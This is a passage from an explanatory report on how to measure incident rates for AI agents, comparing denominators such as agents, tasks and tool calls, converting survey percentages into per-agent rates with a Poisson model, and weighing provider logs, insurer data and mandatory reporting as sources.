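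Agents have no obvious equivalent of a mile. The main candidates are organisations, agents, tasks and tool calls. Santoro describes the same difficulty in hospitals, which could count every output of a model, every clinical decision the model informs or every patient encounter in which it is active. Each choice would give a different rate for the same harms.

The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between firms. Suppose firm A has ten customer-service agents that together complete 100,000 short tasks a year, with three tool calls per task, and has two incidents. Firm B has 100 coding agents that together complete 10,000 long tasks a year, with 100 tool calls per task, and has four incidents. Firm A has more incidents per agent and per tool call, but firm B has more per task.

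| Denominator | Firm A | Firm B | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per organisation | 2 | 4 | B |
| Per agent-year | 0.2 | 0.04 | A |
| Per 10,000 tasks | 0.2 | 4 | B |
| Per million tool calls | 6.7 | 4 | A |

Organisations are the easiest to count, but a rate per organisation mostly reflects which ones run the most agents. Counting agents requires a rule for what counts as one, because a firm might count a mail agent that calls four others as one agent or five. The count would also need to be in agent-years, so that a permanent assistant has more weight than an agent that exists for ten minutes.

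Counting incidents per task is closer to what a firm wants to know, such as how many refunds an agent handles for each one that goes wrong. But tasks range in size from answering an email to rewriting an accounting system. Tool calls are precise and software can log them automatically, but most are harmless searches. If an agent became less efficient and made twice as many calls per task with the same number of incidents, its incident rate per call would halve even though it was no safer.

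Incidents per completed task, grouped by task type and by the agent's permissions, are probably the best basis for comparing products. A firm could then compare mail agents that send messages freely with those that only write drafts. For prompt injection, it would also need to measure how much outside content the agents read.

Even a reliable incident rate would not prove that agents make matters worse, because clerks also send files to the wrong person and pay fraudulent invoices. Santoro makes this point about medicine, where showing that AI caused bad outcomes requires a comparison with care that doesn't use it.

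### What a survey percentage would imply

Surveys report the share of firms with at least one incident, and a simple model can convert that into a rate. Assume that every firm runs *n* agents, that each agent has incidents at the same constant rate *r* per year, and that incidents occur independently. The number of incidents at a firm then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. The probability that a firm has at least one in a year is:

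*P = 1 − e^(−rn)*, which gives *r = −ln(1 − P) / n*

ServiceNow found that 88% of UK respondents' firms had an incident, which leaves 12% without one. The average firm would then have −ln(0.12), or about 2.12, incidents a year. Dividing that by the number of agents gives the rate per agent. The second row uses VentureBeat's 18% for confirmed incidents.

| Share of firms affected | Incidents per firm per year | Rate per agent-year, 100 agents per firm | Rate per agent-year, 1,000 agents per firm |
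|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.12 | 0.021 | 0.0021 |
| 18% | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |

These figures are illustrative and don't estimate how often agents have incidents. With 100 agents per firm, 88% corresponds to one incident per agent every 47 years, and with 1,000 agents, to one every 470 years. An alarming percentage can therefore occur even when each agent seldom fails. The rate varies by a factor of about 100 depending on which survey and how many agents per firm are used, and hardly any survey reports both incidents and the number of agents.

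The calculation uses the answers as given, whatever respondents counted as an incident. It also assumes that incidents are independent and equally likely at every firm, although a firm with poor controls may have many.

A survey on a different subject shows how much the last assumption can matter. Akamai's *Security Leaders Cite AI as a Risk Multiplier for APIs* (2026) reports that 87% of 1,840 respondents had an API security incident in the past year. By the Poisson formula, that implies an average of about 2.0 incidents per organisation, but the respondents reported an average of 3.5, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *API attacks surge as AI exposure raises cyber risk* (2026). If every organisation had faced that higher rate, about 97% would have had at least one incident. Akamai's respondents may have miscounted, but the gap is what one would expect if some organisations have many more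 incidents than others, because the formula then underestimates the average.

### Data that would give a rate

The companies that supply models and agent platforms hold much of the exposure data. They could use their logs to determine how many tasks agents complete, which tools agents call and how often agents read outside content. They could also search for known attacks, or ask investigators to examine a random sample of tasks.

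The sample would have to be very large. An agent that completes 100 tasks a day completes 36,500 a year, so at 0.021 incidents per agent-year, investigators would find one incident in about 1.7 million tasks. People couldn't read that many, so software would have to select suspicious cases, and investigators would then need to check some of the others to estimate how many incidents the software had missed. A provider also can't see all the consequences of an agent's actions. It may have a record of the call that sent the salary list, but only the firm would know whether the recipient was a stranger. Some customers don't let the provider store any data.

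Insurers have a reason to collect data on both incidents and agent use, because they need both to set prices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance as one use of incident reports. An insurer could ask each customer how many agents it runs, what they are allowed to do and how many tasks they complete, and compare the answers with its claims. Because it would examine claims before paying them, they would be better checked than answers to an anonymous questionnaire. The data would leave out uninsured firms, losses too small to claim for and harm to people who never seek compensation.

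Insurers may also decline to cover the risk. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims. If such exclusions become common, firms will have less reason to report agent losses to insurers, who will then have fewer claims from which to calculate a rate.

Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns that the voluntary reports in its Aviation Safety Reporting System can't be used to estimate the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend. Voluntary reports to SAFE would have the same limitation, even if its members reported honestly, because nobody would know how many incidents had gone unreported.

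Mandatory reports could provide a rate if they came with usage counts, as they do for autonomous vehicles. A regulator could require every provider above a certain size to file the number of agent tasks completed each quarter, grouped by type and permissions, along with all incidents that meet a common definition. It would also need to audit some providers, since companies can't report incidents they fail to notice. Providers with no incidents would have to file their task counts too, because omitting them would inflate the rate.
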